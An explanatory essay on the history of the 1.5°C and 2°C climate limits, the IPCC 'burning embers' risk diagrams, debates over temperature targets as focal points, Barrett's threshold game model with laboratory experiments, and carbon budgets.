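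In the Wilson Center's *Small Island States and the Paris Agreement*, Burkett presents the liability clause as a concession made to secure Article 8, not the temperature goal. The clause rules out only claims based on Article 8. Burkett argues that countries may still have claims under general international law, although she thinks opponents could use the treaty to argue otherwise. Still, the parties had to accept the clause and the temperature goal as part of one package. The United States had resisted both 1.5°C and legal remedies earlier in the negotiations. It eventually accepted 1.5°C in softened form but had compensation excluded in writing, which suggests it expected compensation to be more expensive.

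### The IPCC is asked for a report

Paragraph 21 of the Paris decision invited the IPCC to produce a special report in 2018 on the impacts of 1.5°C of warming and the emission paths that would lead to it. Governments thus put 1.5°C in a treaty before asking scientists to assess it, whereas experts had proposed the 2°C limit some years before governments took it up.

The request caused some discomfort. In CICERO's *Introducing 1.5*, Hélène Guillemot, a French researcher who studies climate science, gave three reasons: few studies of 1.5°C existed and there was little time to produce more, every government would examine the text for its diplomatic implications, and many researchers found the target itself problematic. For *Taking science by surprise*, Livingston and Rummukainen (2020) interviewed some of the report's authors and traced its origins through documents. They found that the political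 decision had shaped the research agenda, and that the IPCC had helped to organise new science as well as assessing existing work. In their account, 1.5°C acquired its scientific meaning through political negotiation and changed from an unrealistic political target into a symbol of climate action.

Negotiators determined that researchers would compare 1.5°C with 2°C, but they did not dictate the results, since the way a coral reef responds to heat does not depend on who requested the comparison. Politics may have had more influence on the modelling of how the world could stay within the limit. Van Beek, Oomen and colleagues (2022) found in *Navigating the political* that modellers and policymakers repeatedly adjusted to each other, so that each made the goal look more legitimate to the other. Some modellers had to weigh what the policy process needed against their own view of what was realistic.

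The IPCC published *Global Warming of 1.5°C* in October 2018. Its main comparisons between the two limits were these:

| | At 1.5°C | At 2°C |
|---|---|---|
| Decline of tropical coral reefs | A further 70–90% | More than 99% |
| Sea-level rise by 2100, compared with 1986–2005 | About 26–77 cm | About 10 cm more |
| People exposed to the risks of rising seas | Up to 10 million fewer than at 2°C | – |

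The last row assumes the 2010 population and no adaptation. The report also estimated that limiting warming to 1.5°C could reduce the number of people both exposed to climate risks and susceptible to poverty by up to several hundred million by 2050. It revised the remaining carbon budget and gave milestones for 2030 and 2050.

These findings were useful to the islands but not reassuring. The coral estimate was worse than the one in the expert dialogue, where experts had hoped that up to half the reefs might survive at 1.5°C. Climate Analytics' *Key Messages for Small Island Developing States* (2018) stressed that small islands would face several serious and connected risks even at 1.5°C, and that some losses might be irreversible. Advocates could therefore no longer present 1.5°C as safe, only as much less harmful than 2°C.

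At the UN conference in Katowice, Poland, that December, AOSIS asked for a formal decision that referred to the report and for stronger national pledges by 2020. The islands and many other countries wanted the conference to "welcome" the report. Saudi Arabia, the United States, Russia and Kuwait would agree only to "note" it, which in diplomatic usage avoids implying approval. The committee handling the matter could not agree on a text. The conference's final decision welcomed the report's "timely completion" and invited governments to use it, but did not welcome its findings.

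### Why the campaign succeeded

Morgan and colleagues give much of the credit to the islands' moral authority. The islands had done almost nothing to cause a problem that might end their existence, and few governments wanted to tell them publicly that this was acceptable. This argument clearly mattered, but it was just as strong in Copenhagen, where the islands made it to the same governments with a similar number of supporters and lost.

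Benjamin and Thomas (2016) write in *1.5 To Stay Alive* that the goal "resulted mainly from" the expert dialogue. This fits the timing better, and the resistance in Bonn suggests that opponents took the dialogue seriously. But "mainly" is probably too strong. The experts had admitted they knew little about 1.5°C, and a government that wanted to keep 2°C could have quoted what the dialogue's report said about the costs and risks of going lower. The dialogue made the islands' demand respectable, but the demand became hard to refuse only when de Brum's coalition brought in the United States and Brazil and left any remaining opponents looking isolated. Morgan and colleagues interviewed Pacific negotiators and are openly sympathetic to them, so their history may give diplomacy more weight than an account written from Washington or Beijing would.

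The form of the treaty had also changed between Copenhagen and Paris, and this may have mattered as much as anything the islands did. In Copenhagen, governments were arguing about who would have to make binding cuts, and a lower limit implied deeper cuts. By 2015 they had settled on a system in which each country would choose its own pledge, so a large emitter could accept 1.5°C without changing its plans.

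Critics have concluded that the agreement was easy to reach because few governments expected to meet the goal. Burkett called it "almost entirely illusory" soon after the conference, since the treaty did not require countries to stop using fossil fuels. Cointe and Guillemot (2023), in *A history of the 1.5°C target*, ask how an "unreachable target" became the reference for climate action. The Paris decision supports the critics, because in it governments admitted that their pledges were not enough even for 2°C. The pledges have improved since, but Steig, Lövbrand and colleagues (2026), in *The Show Must Go On*, still cite a UN estimate that they lead to 2.8°C of warming by the end of the century. During the conference, Webster reported a related worry that governments might use agreement on 1.5°C as an excuse for doing less elsewhere.

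Accepting 1.5°C committed the big emitters to little, which helps explain why they gave way and why they fought harder over compensation than over temperature. It explains less well why anyone resisted. Australia refused to put 1.5°C into a non-binding regional statement. Saudi Arabia opposed it before Paris, when it tried to keep the expert findings out of a decision, and again afterwards in Katowice. Both governments seem to have expected others to use the number against them, even if the treaty could not force them to act on it.

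## The IPCC's "burning embers" diagrams of rising risk

The IPCC leaves the choice of a temperature limit to governments, but it shows them how risks grow as the world warms. Its best-known figure for this, nicknamed the "burning embers", is a row of bars whose colour deepens from white through yellow and red to purple as the temperature rises. The figure first appeared in the IPCC's third assessment in 2001 and was meant to help readers decide for themselves what counted as "dangerous" climate change under Article 2 of the climate convention.

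### How to read the diagram

The vertical axis usually shows global warming above the pre-industrial level, and each bar represents one kind of risk. A reader picks a temperature and looks across to see what colour each bar has reached. *Climate change risks illustrated by the IPCC "burning embers"* (Marbaix, Magnan and colleagues, 2024) sets out the scale the IPCC has used since its fifth assessment in 2014. White means that scientists cannot detect any impact and attribute it to climate change. Yellow means moderate risk, where scientists can detect impacts and attribute them to climate change with at least medium confidence. Red means high risk, with severe and widespread impacts. Purple means very high risk, with severe impacts that are irreversible or persistent and little scope to adapt.

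In the main version, the bars represent five broad "reasons for concern":

| Reason for concern | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unique and threatened systems | Loss of distinctive ecosystems or ways of life | Coral reefs |
| Extreme weather events | Harm from more frequent or intense extremes | Floods |
| Distribution of impacts | Harm that falls unevenly | Greater vulnerability of developing countries |
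| Global aggregate impacts | Total damage, added up worldwide | Net economic losses |
| Large-scale singular events | Abrupt or irreversible changes to major parts of the climate system | Collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet |

The 2001 figure used several bars because the IPCC concluded that no single measure could capture everything governments might care about. A total of economic losses, for example, reveals little about how many people climate change will harm or what will happen to ecosystems. The bars also change colour at very different temperatures. In the fifth assessment, the risk to unique and threatened systems became high at roughly 1°C, and the risk of large-scale singular events at around 3°C.

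Each colour fades into the next over a range of temperatures because the experts are uncertain where the risk changes. Since the fifth assessment, they have also rated their confidence in each transition. They had high confidence in the temperatures at which the risks to unique systems and from extreme weather became moderate, but only medium confidence in the transitions for large-scale singular events, because the timing of ice-sheet loss is hard to project.

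The IPCC chose temperature for the axis because it could relate most research on impacts to temperature, and temperature to greenhouse gas concentrations. The drawback is that the figure cannot show how fast warming happens. A world that reached 2°C over two centuries would have more time to adapt than one that got there in a few decades, but the figure would show both in the same colour.

### How experts place the colours

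Experts use judgement to decide where the colours change, as no formula converts research findings into colours. *Burning Embers* (Zommers, Marbaix and colleagues, 2020), a review whose authors include several people who worked on the figure, reports that the 2001 team debated the published evidence at its meetings and placed the transitions by consensus, but kept no systematic record of how it did so.

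*Epistemic geographies of climate change*, a doctoral thesis by Mahony (2013), draws on 13 interviews with scientists involved in the figure. One recalled that the team had few data points for some parts of the figure and none for others. Another said they had blurred the colours deliberately so that nobody would take the figure for an "on-off switch", with 1.9°C good and 2.1°C bad. They removed green from the cool end because people interpreted it as "no risk". One draft had some blue in the economic bar because several studies had found that slight warming would bring net gains. Other studies had not, and the team took it out. An economist remembered that everyone was so tired of arguing that they accepted "a bit more red than we actually had agreed on", assuming that nobody would take the figure seriously.

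Later teams worked more systematically. For the fourth assessment, in 2007, the authors judged impacts by six criteria, including their size, timing, reversibility and likelihood. They left a seventh, the importance of the system at risk, for policymakers to judge. For the fifth assessment, authors across the report identified 102 "key risks", which the team sorted into eight groups and matched to the five reasons for concern.

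The IPCC's 2019 report on climate change and land went further and adopted expert elicitation, a formal procedure for collecting and combining expert judgements. According to Zommers and colleagues, the team reviewed more than 300 articles and entered the evidence in a shared database. Eight of the report's authors then agreed on what each level of risk would mean. For instance, they would call a risk moderate if it was likely to harm fewer than a million people, or between 50 and 300 million hectares of land.

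In the first round, each expert separately gave a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate for the temperature of every transition, with reasons. The organisers removed the names, plotted the answers and sent them to the whole group. The experts could revise their estimates in a second round, and in a third they discussed each transition with a facilitator until they agreed. For the stability of food supplies, the estimates for moderate and very high risk moved closer together between the first two rounds, while those for high risk hardly changed. The experts also had to make a trade-off, because a narrow transition is more useful to policymakers but usually warrants less confidence.

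Anonymity makes it harder for one forceful expert to dominate, and written reasons allow others to check the result. But eight people who have read the same articles and seen one another's answers may still agree on a wrong answer. Zommers and colleagues concede that the group could have been more diverse and its criteria clearer. For another 2019 report, on the oceans and ice, experts instead scored nine factors, such as coastal flooding and the density of buildings and other assets, and converted the totals into colours. They did this twice, once assuming modest adaptation to rising seas and once assuming as much as possible.

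### Omission in 2007 and later versions

The 2007 assessment updated the five reasons for concern in words but contained no new version of the figure. According to Mahony, a small group of American authors decided over dinner to propose one. It was too late to include it in their chapter, so they offered it for the summary that governments would approve in Brussels that April. Italy and Spain supported it, Switzerland found it too vague, and the United States suggested moving it to a later report. The next day the meeting agreed to leave it out. Stephen Schneider, who helped lead the chapter, said that the United States, China, Russia and Saudi Arabia had objected that the figure was "too much of a judgment". Opponents also had a procedural argument, because the figure was not in the chapter being summarised.

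Joel Smith, Schneider and colleagues published the updated embers in 2009 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They had tried *Nature* and *Science* first, where criticisms included that the work was subjective and that its judgements were hard to trace.

The figure returned to the IPCC's own reports in 2014, with purple added. Mahony wrote in a blog post, *Red mist descending* (2014), that governments seem to have argued over whether it should mark policy targets such as 1.5°C. The IPCC used embers again in its 2018 report on 1.5°C and much more widely in the rest of its sixth assessment cycle. Marbaix, Magnan and colleagues (2025) compiled a database of embers and found that almost 90 per cent of them came from that cycle. Many of these describe particular risks or regions, though the regional ones cover only about half the world.

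It is not yet clear how the IPCC's seventh assessment will use the embers. Marbaix and colleagues want its authors to record the reasons for every transition, cover the missing regions and treat adaptation consistently. Governments agreed on outlines for the three main reports in February 2025 but not on a timetable, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025). The Pacific news service PINA reported in mid-2026 that they still had not agreed on one. The IPCC (2026) opened a first draft to expert reviewers that August, but this draft covers physical science, and the main embers have come from the report on impacts.

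### Why the transitions moved

In most cases, each new assessment has found more risk at a given temperature than the one before. The change is greatest for large-scale singular events. In 2001 the experts thought this risk would become high at about 5.5°C, but the estimate fell to around 3°C in the fifth assessment and below 2°C in the 2018 report. Averaged over all five reasons for concern, the midpoint between moderate and high risk fell by 1.35°C between the third and fourth assessments.

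Zommers and colleagues attribute most of this to new research. Evidence from the last warm period between ice ages indicated that ice sheets had shrunk substantially when the world was at most 2°C warmer than in pre-industrial times. Later observations suggested that the West Antarctic ice sheet had already begun an unstable retreat. On other reasons for concern, researchers had learned more about extreme weather and identified vulnerable regions more clearly, especially in Africa.

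Other explanations are possible, because the people and the definitions also changed. Only two of the 19 people who wrote the relevant chapter in 2007 had worked on the 2001 version. Zommers and colleagues acknowledge that a full explanation would need more analysis than they did. Better measurement of past warming was not a major cause of the latest changes. Marbaix and colleagues calculate that it would have shifted the fifth assessment's transitions by only 0.08°C, while several transitions moved by roughly 1°C between the fifth and sixth assessments.

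Not all the transitions have moved to lower temperatures, as they might have if each team had simply wanted to sound more alarmed than the last. For unique and threatened systems, the temperature at which risk becomes high has stayed fairly stable. For extreme weather, the levels of risk began at slightly higher temperatures in the fifth assessment than in the fourth, probably in part because the fifth required evidence that climate change had caused the impacts. For large-scale singular events, the transition to high risk began at 1.0°C in the 2018 report but at 1.5°C in the sixth assessment, according to the *Dataset corresponding to the « Reasons for concern » about climate change impacts* (2023).

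### The judgements behind the colours

Mahony (2015), in *Climate change and the geographies of objectivity*, studied the figure's political history. Some people embraced it, others rejected it, and it has been used to argue both for and against the existence of a global threshold of danger. His earlier thesis gives the details, many of them from governments' comments on draft IPCC chapters. American reviewers of the 2001 report called the evidence on future impacts "very speculative" and did not think it was good enough to guide policy. A German reviewer worried that the figure was too reassuring, because printing it in black and white made serious effects appear to begin only at 2°C or 3°C, although corals were already bleaching and glaciers retreating.

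Mahony explains the difference partly by political culture. In his account, American officials tend to trust numbers and want proof of harm before they regulate, whereas German law gives more weight to precaution. Schneider had a simpler explanation for the events in Brussels: the four objectors (the United States, China, Russia and Saudi Arabia) depended on fossil fuels. American political culture cannot account for the objections from the other three countries. Dependence on fossil fuels does not fully explain the four countries' positions either, since they did not always act as a bloc. At the same meeting, Russia opposed an attempt by the United States and Saudi Arabia to remove a reference to Article 2.

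Critics also argue that the figure's colours hide value judgements. Mahony points out that an outsider looking at the bars can see almost none of the reasoning that put red at one temperature and not another. The scientists who produced the figure have replied that they never concealed their use of judgement, and that they assess how large a risk is but leave governments to decide whether it is acceptable. Those who wrote the 2009 update added that the judgements behind it had passed three rounds of IPCC review.

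This division of labour has limits. Experts must decide what counts as severe before they can call a risk "high", and they could not have found the rule that harm to fewer than a million people is "moderate" in the scientific literature. Formal elicitation still involves such choices, but it requires the experts to write them down where others can dispute them.

### Choosing a limit from a gradient

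The embers give governments a common scale for comparing risks, which policymakers setting limits for AI do not have. To set a limit, a government still has to decide which bars matter most, which colour it will not accept and how sure it wants to be of avoiding it. A government determined to keep the risk to coral reefs and other unique systems below "high" would have needed a limit of about 1°C. One that cared only about ice sheets and ocean currents could have read the 2001 figure and chosen 5°C.

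Schneider and his colleague Michael Mastrandrea chose the point at which each bar in the 2001 embers began to turn red as a threshold of danger. They then estimated that climate policy might reduce the probability of dangerous change from about 45 per cent to nearly zero. Their threshold was about 1.5°C higher than the EU's 2°C limit, but it would have been lower if they had counted yellow as dangerous.

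The burning embers diagram may well have helped governments defend the 2°C and 1.5°C limits, but it cannot be the source of the 2°C figure, which EU ministers had adopted five years before the first embers appeared. *A methodological framework to operationalize climate risk management*, a study of climate risk in Austria, credits the diagram with informing both goals. *Threshold, budget and deadline* (2021) more cautiously claims that it helped establish the idea of a limit to tolerable warming.

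The most recent embers fit the limits that governments chose. Marbaix and colleagues found that, excluding cases that assume a lot of adaptation, half of the assessed risks go from moderate to high between 1.5°C and about 2–2.3°C. This is a good reason to want a limit in that range, but it does not favour 1.5°C over 1.6°C. If governments had taken their limit directly from the figure, they would have had to renegotiate it after almost every assessment.

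The IPCC did not draw a temperature limit on the embers figure, so people who wanted one have added it themselves. A report from a scientific conference held before the 2009 Copenhagen talks printed the embers with a "2°C guardrail" across all five bars. A draft chapter of the IPCC's 2007 assessment had marked the EU's limit on a different graph as a threshold of dangerous change. Australia objected that the EU's endorsement was a political matter, and the authors agreed to remove the reference. The published version kept the line in the same place, 1.4°C above the 1990 temperature, but labelled it "representative threshold".

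## Whether an arbitrary number can coordinate anyone

Scientists have found no point near 2°C at which the whole climate changes abruptly, and both temperature limits depended on judgements that others might have made differently. Several critics have concluded that such a number is a poor foundation for policy. Supporters answer that governments can still coordinate around an arbitrary number, as drivers do around a speed limit. Whether they are right depends on the kind of problem governments face, a question economists have studied with models and laboratory games.

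### The charge against 2°C

A year before the Paris conference, the political scientist David Victor and the astrophysicist Charles Kennel called on governments to drop the 2°C goal. In *Climate policy* (2014) they conceded that it "offered a simple focal point" but saw little science behind it. Their main objection was that a government cannot control the global temperature the way it controls its taxes and building rules. The temperature depends on everyone's emissions, and scientists can give the size of its response only as a probability. A temperature goal therefore does not specify what any particular government should do. Diplomats who negotiate for one "do not know what they are signing up to", Kennel said in UC San Diego's *‘Ditch the 2° C Warming Goal’*.

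Victor and Kennel thought this vagueness made it easy for politicians to pretend to act. The goal sounds firm but concerns the future, so politicians can endorse it while doing little, and can also put off preparing for the warming that follows. Victor and Kennel already considered 2°C "effectively unachievable". They wanted governments to track a set of "vital signs" instead, including greenhouse gas concentrations, the heat content of the oceans and temperatures at high latitudes. Their model was the UN's Millennium Development Goals, eight broad aims that officials had turned into 21 targets and 60 indicators. They also complained that surface temperature had barely risen for 16 years while the oceans kept absorbing heat. The surface has since warmed fast, which weakens that part of their case.

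The climate scientists Knutti, Rogelj and colleagues made a narrower criticism in *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target* (2016), writing that no scientific assessment had ever justified 2°C as a safe level of warming. They saw little evidence of a single threshold for the whole planet, though many kinds of harm grow faster than the temperature does. Very hot days, for example, become about six times as common with 1°C of warming and more than 20 times as common with 2°C. This acceleration is a reason to stop warming early, but it does not show at what temperature. Knutti and colleagues also wrote that the target had failed to bring about the emission cuts it required.

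Oliver Geden, a German policy researcher, told Scientific American that a global limit diffuses responsibility because it is addressed to humanity as a whole and to nobody in particular. He preferred the goal of cutting carbon emissions to zero, which a single country or company can also adopt.

In *The Two Degree Temperature Target is Arbitrary and Untethered*, the American political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. argues that the 2°C target has lost whatever basis it once had. He repeats the German advisory council's calculation from past climates using newer evidence. In 2021 the IPCC estimated that the last warm period between ice ages was 0.5°C to 1.5°C warmer than pre-industrial times. Pielke adds the council's half-degree margin to the lowest figure and gets a limit of 1°C, which the world has already passed. His result depends heavily on using the lowest figure, since the middle of the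 range would give 1.5°C and the top would give 2°C again. But he has a point that governments no longer rely on the argument that produced their target, and would probably keep the target if the argument failed.

### Replies to the critics

Pielke calls 2°C an "anchoring device", a term from a 1998 study of climate science for a figure that people hold steady so that new findings do not unsettle the policies built on it. He thinks governments should reconsider the target. On the blog RealClimate (2014), the climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf instead described its stability as an important advantage over a concentration target, which governments might have to renegotiate as estimates of climate sensitivity changed.

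Other measures also have uncertainties. Victor answered his critics in *Getting over the 2 degree limit on global warming*, where he credited Michael Oppenheimer with the best summary of the dispute. Oppenheimer had agreed that emissions determine temperature only probabilistically, but pointed out that CO2 concentration also determines most of the harm only probabilistically. Whether governments choose a measure close to what they control or one close to what they fear, the link between the two is uncertain.

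Knutti and colleagues doubted the figure of 2°C but concluded that temperature was the best quantity to limit. Scientists have measured it for more than a century, and it rises roughly in line with the total CO2 that people have emitted. The record of ocean heat is shorter, and the deep ocean lags the surface by hundreds of years. Rahmstorf also argued for temperature, satirizing the alternative in a spoof news report set in 2027, in which world leaders celebrate a new limit on ocean heat of 10²⁴ joules as much easier for the public to grasp.

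The charge of pretence is harder to answer, because governments did endorse 2°C while pledging far less than it required. Victor pointed out that even the 2010 Cancún decision "recognizes" the limit in a paragraph that comes before the text recording what the parties agreed to do. But this does not show that the target caused the inaction. David Roberts, writing in Grist, doubted that the target was what allowed governments to be short-sighted, and defended 2°C as a marker activists could use to measure governments' failure. Governments themselves used it this way in Paris when they noted that their pledges fell short of it. Victor admitted that if he had been a European activist, he too would have pushed for a simple "tote board" number.

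The two sides also disagreed about whether the 2°C target could still be met. Rahmstorf cited an IPCC estimate that meeting it would cost 0.06 per cent of world output a year. Victor, who had helped write the summary containing that figure, replied that it came from only 14 model runs. Those runs assumed that all countries would cooperate almost at once and would have every technology available, including power stations that burn plants and bury the CO2, none of which existed. Under less ideal assumptions, the cost rose up to threefold and some models could not stay within the limit.

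Victor and Kennel had compared their vital signs to the several readings a doctor takes. Hare, Schleußner and Schaeffer responded in *UN climate change talks* that abandoning the goal would be like doctors dithering over a critically ill patient. In *Why the right climate target was agreed in Paris*, Schellnhuber, Rahmstorf and Winkelmann (2016) defended the range from 1.5°C to 2°C as a reflection of the latest science on large-scale risks. Schellnhuber had earlier told *Der Spiegel* that 2°C was "not a magical limit" and clearly a political goal. These positions are consistent because evidence can support a range while the choice of a number within it is political.

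### The defence of 2°C as a focal point

Jaeger and Jaeger accept most of the critics' claims about the number's origins. They consider three justifications for 2°C and reject two.

The first justification is that warming beyond 2°C would be catastrophic. Jaeger and Jaeger test this on the Atlantic circulation. Experts' estimates of the probability that it will collapse this century ranged from 0 to 80 per cent, while simulations suggested that keeping warming below about 2.5°C could prevent a collapse. The economic damage also looked smaller than "catastrophe" implies, since Norway's fisheries, among the worst affected, earned about 2 per cent of national output. But rising seas over many centuries would justify a limit well below 2°C. The second justification is that 2°C strikes the best balance between costs and benefits. Nordhaus's estimates put that balance at about 3.5°C, but Jaeger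 and Jaeger show that curves fitted to Nicholas Stern's review for the British government could put it near 2°C.

They therefore defend 2°C as a focal point. By 2010 the G8, the large emerging economies and the Copenhagen Accord had all named it, so each government could expect the others to use it, and no rival figure was as prominent. It need not be the best number. Countries could work towards it for some decades and then choose another based on experience. They also think it matters little if warming exceeds 2°C for a while, provided it later comes back down. They note that people sometimes drive too fast, and nobody treats this as an argument against the speed limit.

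Jaeger and Jaeger thought 2°C was a much better focal point than 1.5°C, yet five years later governments put both in the same treaty. The comparison with speed limits also leaves out enforcement. A driver who speeds risks a fine as well as a crash, while a government that ignores the 2°C target mainly risks criticism.

A focal point helps people who want to do what the others are doing. Jaeger and Jaeger call climate policy a coordination game, in which each party will do its part if it expects the rest to do theirs. They believe some countries can cut emissions and prosper even if their competitors do not cut theirs. Most economists have instead described climate policy as a prisoners' dilemma, in which all countries gain if all cut emissions but each gains more by leaving the cuts to others, and pointing to a number does not remove that temptation.

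### Barrett's model

A threshold can turn the dilemma into a coordination game under certain conditions, which the economist Scott Barrett worked out in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (2013). His model assumes that each further cut costs more than the last, but a simpler version with constant costs, close to the one he later used in laboratory experiments, gives the same main result.

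Suppose there are N identical countries. Cutting emissions by one unit costs a country c and gives every country, including that one, a benefit b by slowing gradual warming. If b is smaller than c but N times b is larger than c, the world gains from each unit but the country that makes the cut loses, so no country acting in its own interest would cut anything. Now suppose that every country also suffers a catastrophic loss X if total cuts fall short of a threshold Q.

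Let everyone know Q, and suppose that the other countries each make an equal share of the cuts, Q/N. A country that makes none saves (c − b)Q/N, but it brings on the catastrophe and loses X. It will therefore do its share as long as

X ≥ (c − b)Q/N.

With N = 10, c = 1, b = 0.5, X = 15 and Q = 150, each country's share is 15 units. The net cost of a share is 0.5 × 15 = 7.5, which is less than the loss of 15, so no country wants to drop out, and economists call this an equilibrium. Another, worse equilibrium is that nobody cuts anything, because a country acting alone would have to cut all 150 units, at a net cost of 75, to avoid a loss of 15. The countries only have to settle on the good equilibrium, and a treaty can help them do that. In Barrett's words, "nature herself enforces" the agreement.

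Suppose instead that Q could be anywhere between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely. The average is still 150 and the loss is still 15. Call the width of the range R, here 100. Within the range, each further unit of cuts lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1/R, or one percentage point, which is worth X/R = 0.15 to the country making it. Further cuts pay that country only if

b + X/R ≥ c.

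The left side is 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65, which is less than the cost of 1, so the country stops cutting. The ten countries together would have gained 6.5 from that unit. Uncertainty about where the threshold lies has brought back the prisoners' dilemma. Cuts would be worthwhile again in this example only if scientists narrowed the range to X/(c − b) = 30 units or less.

Barrett found that uncertainty about the size of the loss matters much less than uncertainty about where the threshold lies. A country can weigh an average loss against the cost of its share of emissions cuts, but if it doesn't know where the threshold is, it has little reason to pay for another unit of cuts that will probably make no difference. The locations of real climate thresholds are uncertain, and estimates for the Atlantic circulation alone span more than 6°C.

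### Games with known and uncertain thresholds

In 2008, Milinski and colleagues published an experiment on avoiding dangerous climate change, which Barrett describes. Students in groups of six received €40 each and played ten rounds without communicating, putting €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund each time. If the fund reached €120, they kept whatever they had left. If it did not, each had a 90 per cent chance of losing that money. If everyone gave €2 a round, each player would keep €20, compared with an expected €4 if everyone gave nothing. Only five of the ten groups reached €120.

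Barrett blamed the lack of communication among the players, and calculated that a treaty among all six would have held. If one player left, the other five would do best to contribute €84 in total, leaving the sixth to supply the missing €36. The sixth would pay, since keeping €4 for certain is as good as a one-in-ten chance of keeping €40. But that player would keep €20 by staying in the treaty, so nobody has a reason to leave.

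Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) found in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* that players who knew the threshold were almost certain to avoid crossing it, even when they did not know how much they would lose if they did. When players did not know where the threshold was, cooperation collapsed.

Two years later they looked for the point at which this happens. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), 500 students in Magdeburg, Germany, played in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten cheap chips, costing €0.10 each, and ten expensive ones, costing €1 each. Every chip contributed earned each member of the group €0.05, but everyone lost €15 if the group contributed too few. Each group had only 100 cheap chips, so reaching a threshold of about 150 required some expensive ones. With b at 0.05, far lower than in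 the example above, the model predicts that groups will succeed only if the range of possible thresholds is no wider than 15/0.95, or 15.8 chips. Players first proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

| Chips needed | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
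| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The six other groups in the second row had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping. In the next two rows every group crossed the threshold. Ten groups per row is a small sample, but the change came where the model predicted. Pledges also became less reliable as the range widened, although the pledging rules did not change.

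A single round is an unrealistic picture of climate diplomacy, which goes on for decades while the science improves. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 40 groups of six play ten rounds, with pledges before the first and the sixth. When players knew that they needed $120, 90 per cent of groups reached it. When the threshold could be anything from $0 to $240, only 30 per cent did. Other groups began with the wide range and received a warning halfway through that narrowed it. When the new range was $84 to $156, only 40 per cent reached $120. When it was $108 to $132, 70 per cent did, though with so few groups the improvement could be due to chance. Only a fifth of the groups given the narrowest range contributed the $132 that would have made them safe, although split equally this was just $2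 more per player than $120.

The players were more generous than the theory predicts. In the game with the widest range, groups contributed $101 on average, while self-interest alone should have produced about $11. Hurlstone and colleagues also report earlier evidence that people cooperate more when a threshold is uncertain than when there is none. Talk of "dangerous" climate change may therefore have done some good, even though nobody can say where the danger begins.

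### When the group sets its own target

Most of these games have a threshold built into the rules. An experiment modelled on the Paris Agreement comes closer to governments' situation, because its players also chose a collective target that nothing in the game enforced. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, put 195 students into groups of five. Each student held 5 cheap chips and 15 expensive ones. Groups that contributed 50 chips or fewer were certain to lose €20 per player, and the risk then fell steadily to zero at 100 chips. Contributing an expensive chip cost a player more than it earned them, whatever the others did, but the group did best if everyone contributed all their chips.

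The students proposed targets, and the middle proposal became the group's target. They then made pledges and contributed in two stages. In some groups, players also graded one another from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), as German schools do. The grading took place after the pledges, between the two stages or at the end. A poor grade cost nobody any money, much as a poor review under the Paris Agreement carries no fine.

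In all versions, the average pledge fell short of the target and the average contribution fell short of the pledge. Grading raised pledges, and it also raised targets when it came after the pledges or at the end. Its effect on contributions was weaker. Grading at the end had the best result, with groups giving 19 per cent more than those without grades and the average risk of catastrophe falling from 84 to 62 per cent. That improvement would be worthwhile if real, but the difference in contributions was not quite statistically significant.

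The targets were of some use. Players in groups with higher targets pledged more, expected more of one another and contributed more, though this may be partly because cooperative people choose high targets. High pledges and expectations also went with both high and low contributions, so a player who trusted them could still be let down. The graders seem to have noticed this, because they stopped rewarding large pledges once they could see contributions, and at the end they marked down players who had promised a lot.

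### The penalty that an agreed limit lacks

These results suggest that the defenders of 2°C are right that a limit aligns expectations, but too hopeful about how much it changes behaviour. An agreed limit gives governments a shared goal and a way to judge one another's pledges. In Barrett's model, though, countries cooperate because of X, the loss that follows if they miss the threshold, and agreeing on a number does not create that loss. A world at 2.1°C is somewhat worse off than a world at 1.9°C, but b already covers that gradual harm. Without X, a country makes further cuts only if b is at least c, whether or not governments have agreed on a limit.

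A government that mistakes 2°C for a natural threshold might act as if the threshold were real. The mistake could help for a time, but only if the government believes that the threshold is sharp and its location is known. It may stop believing this once warming passes 2°C.

Countries can change the other terms in the model. If clean energy becomes cheap enough that c falls below b, each country will cut emissions for its own sake, and a shared number can then help them plan around the same goal. This is close to what Jaeger and Jaeger hoped for. Governments can also attach a penalty of their own. Barrett and Dannenberg give the example of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, which uses trade restrictions to deter countries from staying out. The Paris Agreement has no similar penalty, although judges in some countries have since ordered their governments to cut emissions further.

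## How a temperature limit becomes a carbon budget

No government controls the global temperature, as Victor and Kennel complained, but scientists can convert a temperature limit into an amount of CO2. They can do this because the warming that CO2 causes is nearly proportional to the total amount people have emitted since industrialisation began, a relationship that several research teams described in 2009.

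### Why the total matters

A team led by the Oxford physicist Myles Allen simulated how the temperature would respond to many emission paths. Peak warming depended on total CO2 emissions and hardly at all on their timing. A press report, *Save 'trillionth tonne' warn Oxford scientists* (2009), presented the result as a limit of one trillion tonnes of carbon, which is 3.67 trillion tonnes of CO2. People had already emitted about half of this. Emitting the full amount would most likely cause 2°C of warming, with an uncertainty range of 1.3°C to 3.9°C. The team's study appeared in the same issue of *Nature* as a related study of emission targets for 2°C by Malte Meinshausen and colleagues. Damon Matthews and colleagues reported in *The proportionality of global warming to cumulative carbon emissions* (2009) that a tonne of CO2 causes about the same warming however much CO2 the air already contains,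 and that the effect lasts for decades to centuries.

This happens because two effects roughly cancel out. Each extra tonne in the air traps a little less heat than the one before, but the oceans and plants absorb a smaller share of each tonne as emissions accumulate, so more of it stays in the air.

Scientists call the ratio between warming and total emissions the transient climate response to cumulative emissions, or TCRE. The current central estimate is 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2. *Estimating and tracking the remaining carbon budget for stringent climate targets* (Rogelj, Forster and colleagues, 2019) reports that the IPCC's fifth assessment gave a likely range of 0.2°C to 0.7°C. It also reports that warming stays proportional to total emissions up to at least 7,300 billion tonnes, far more than the world could emit while staying below 2°C.

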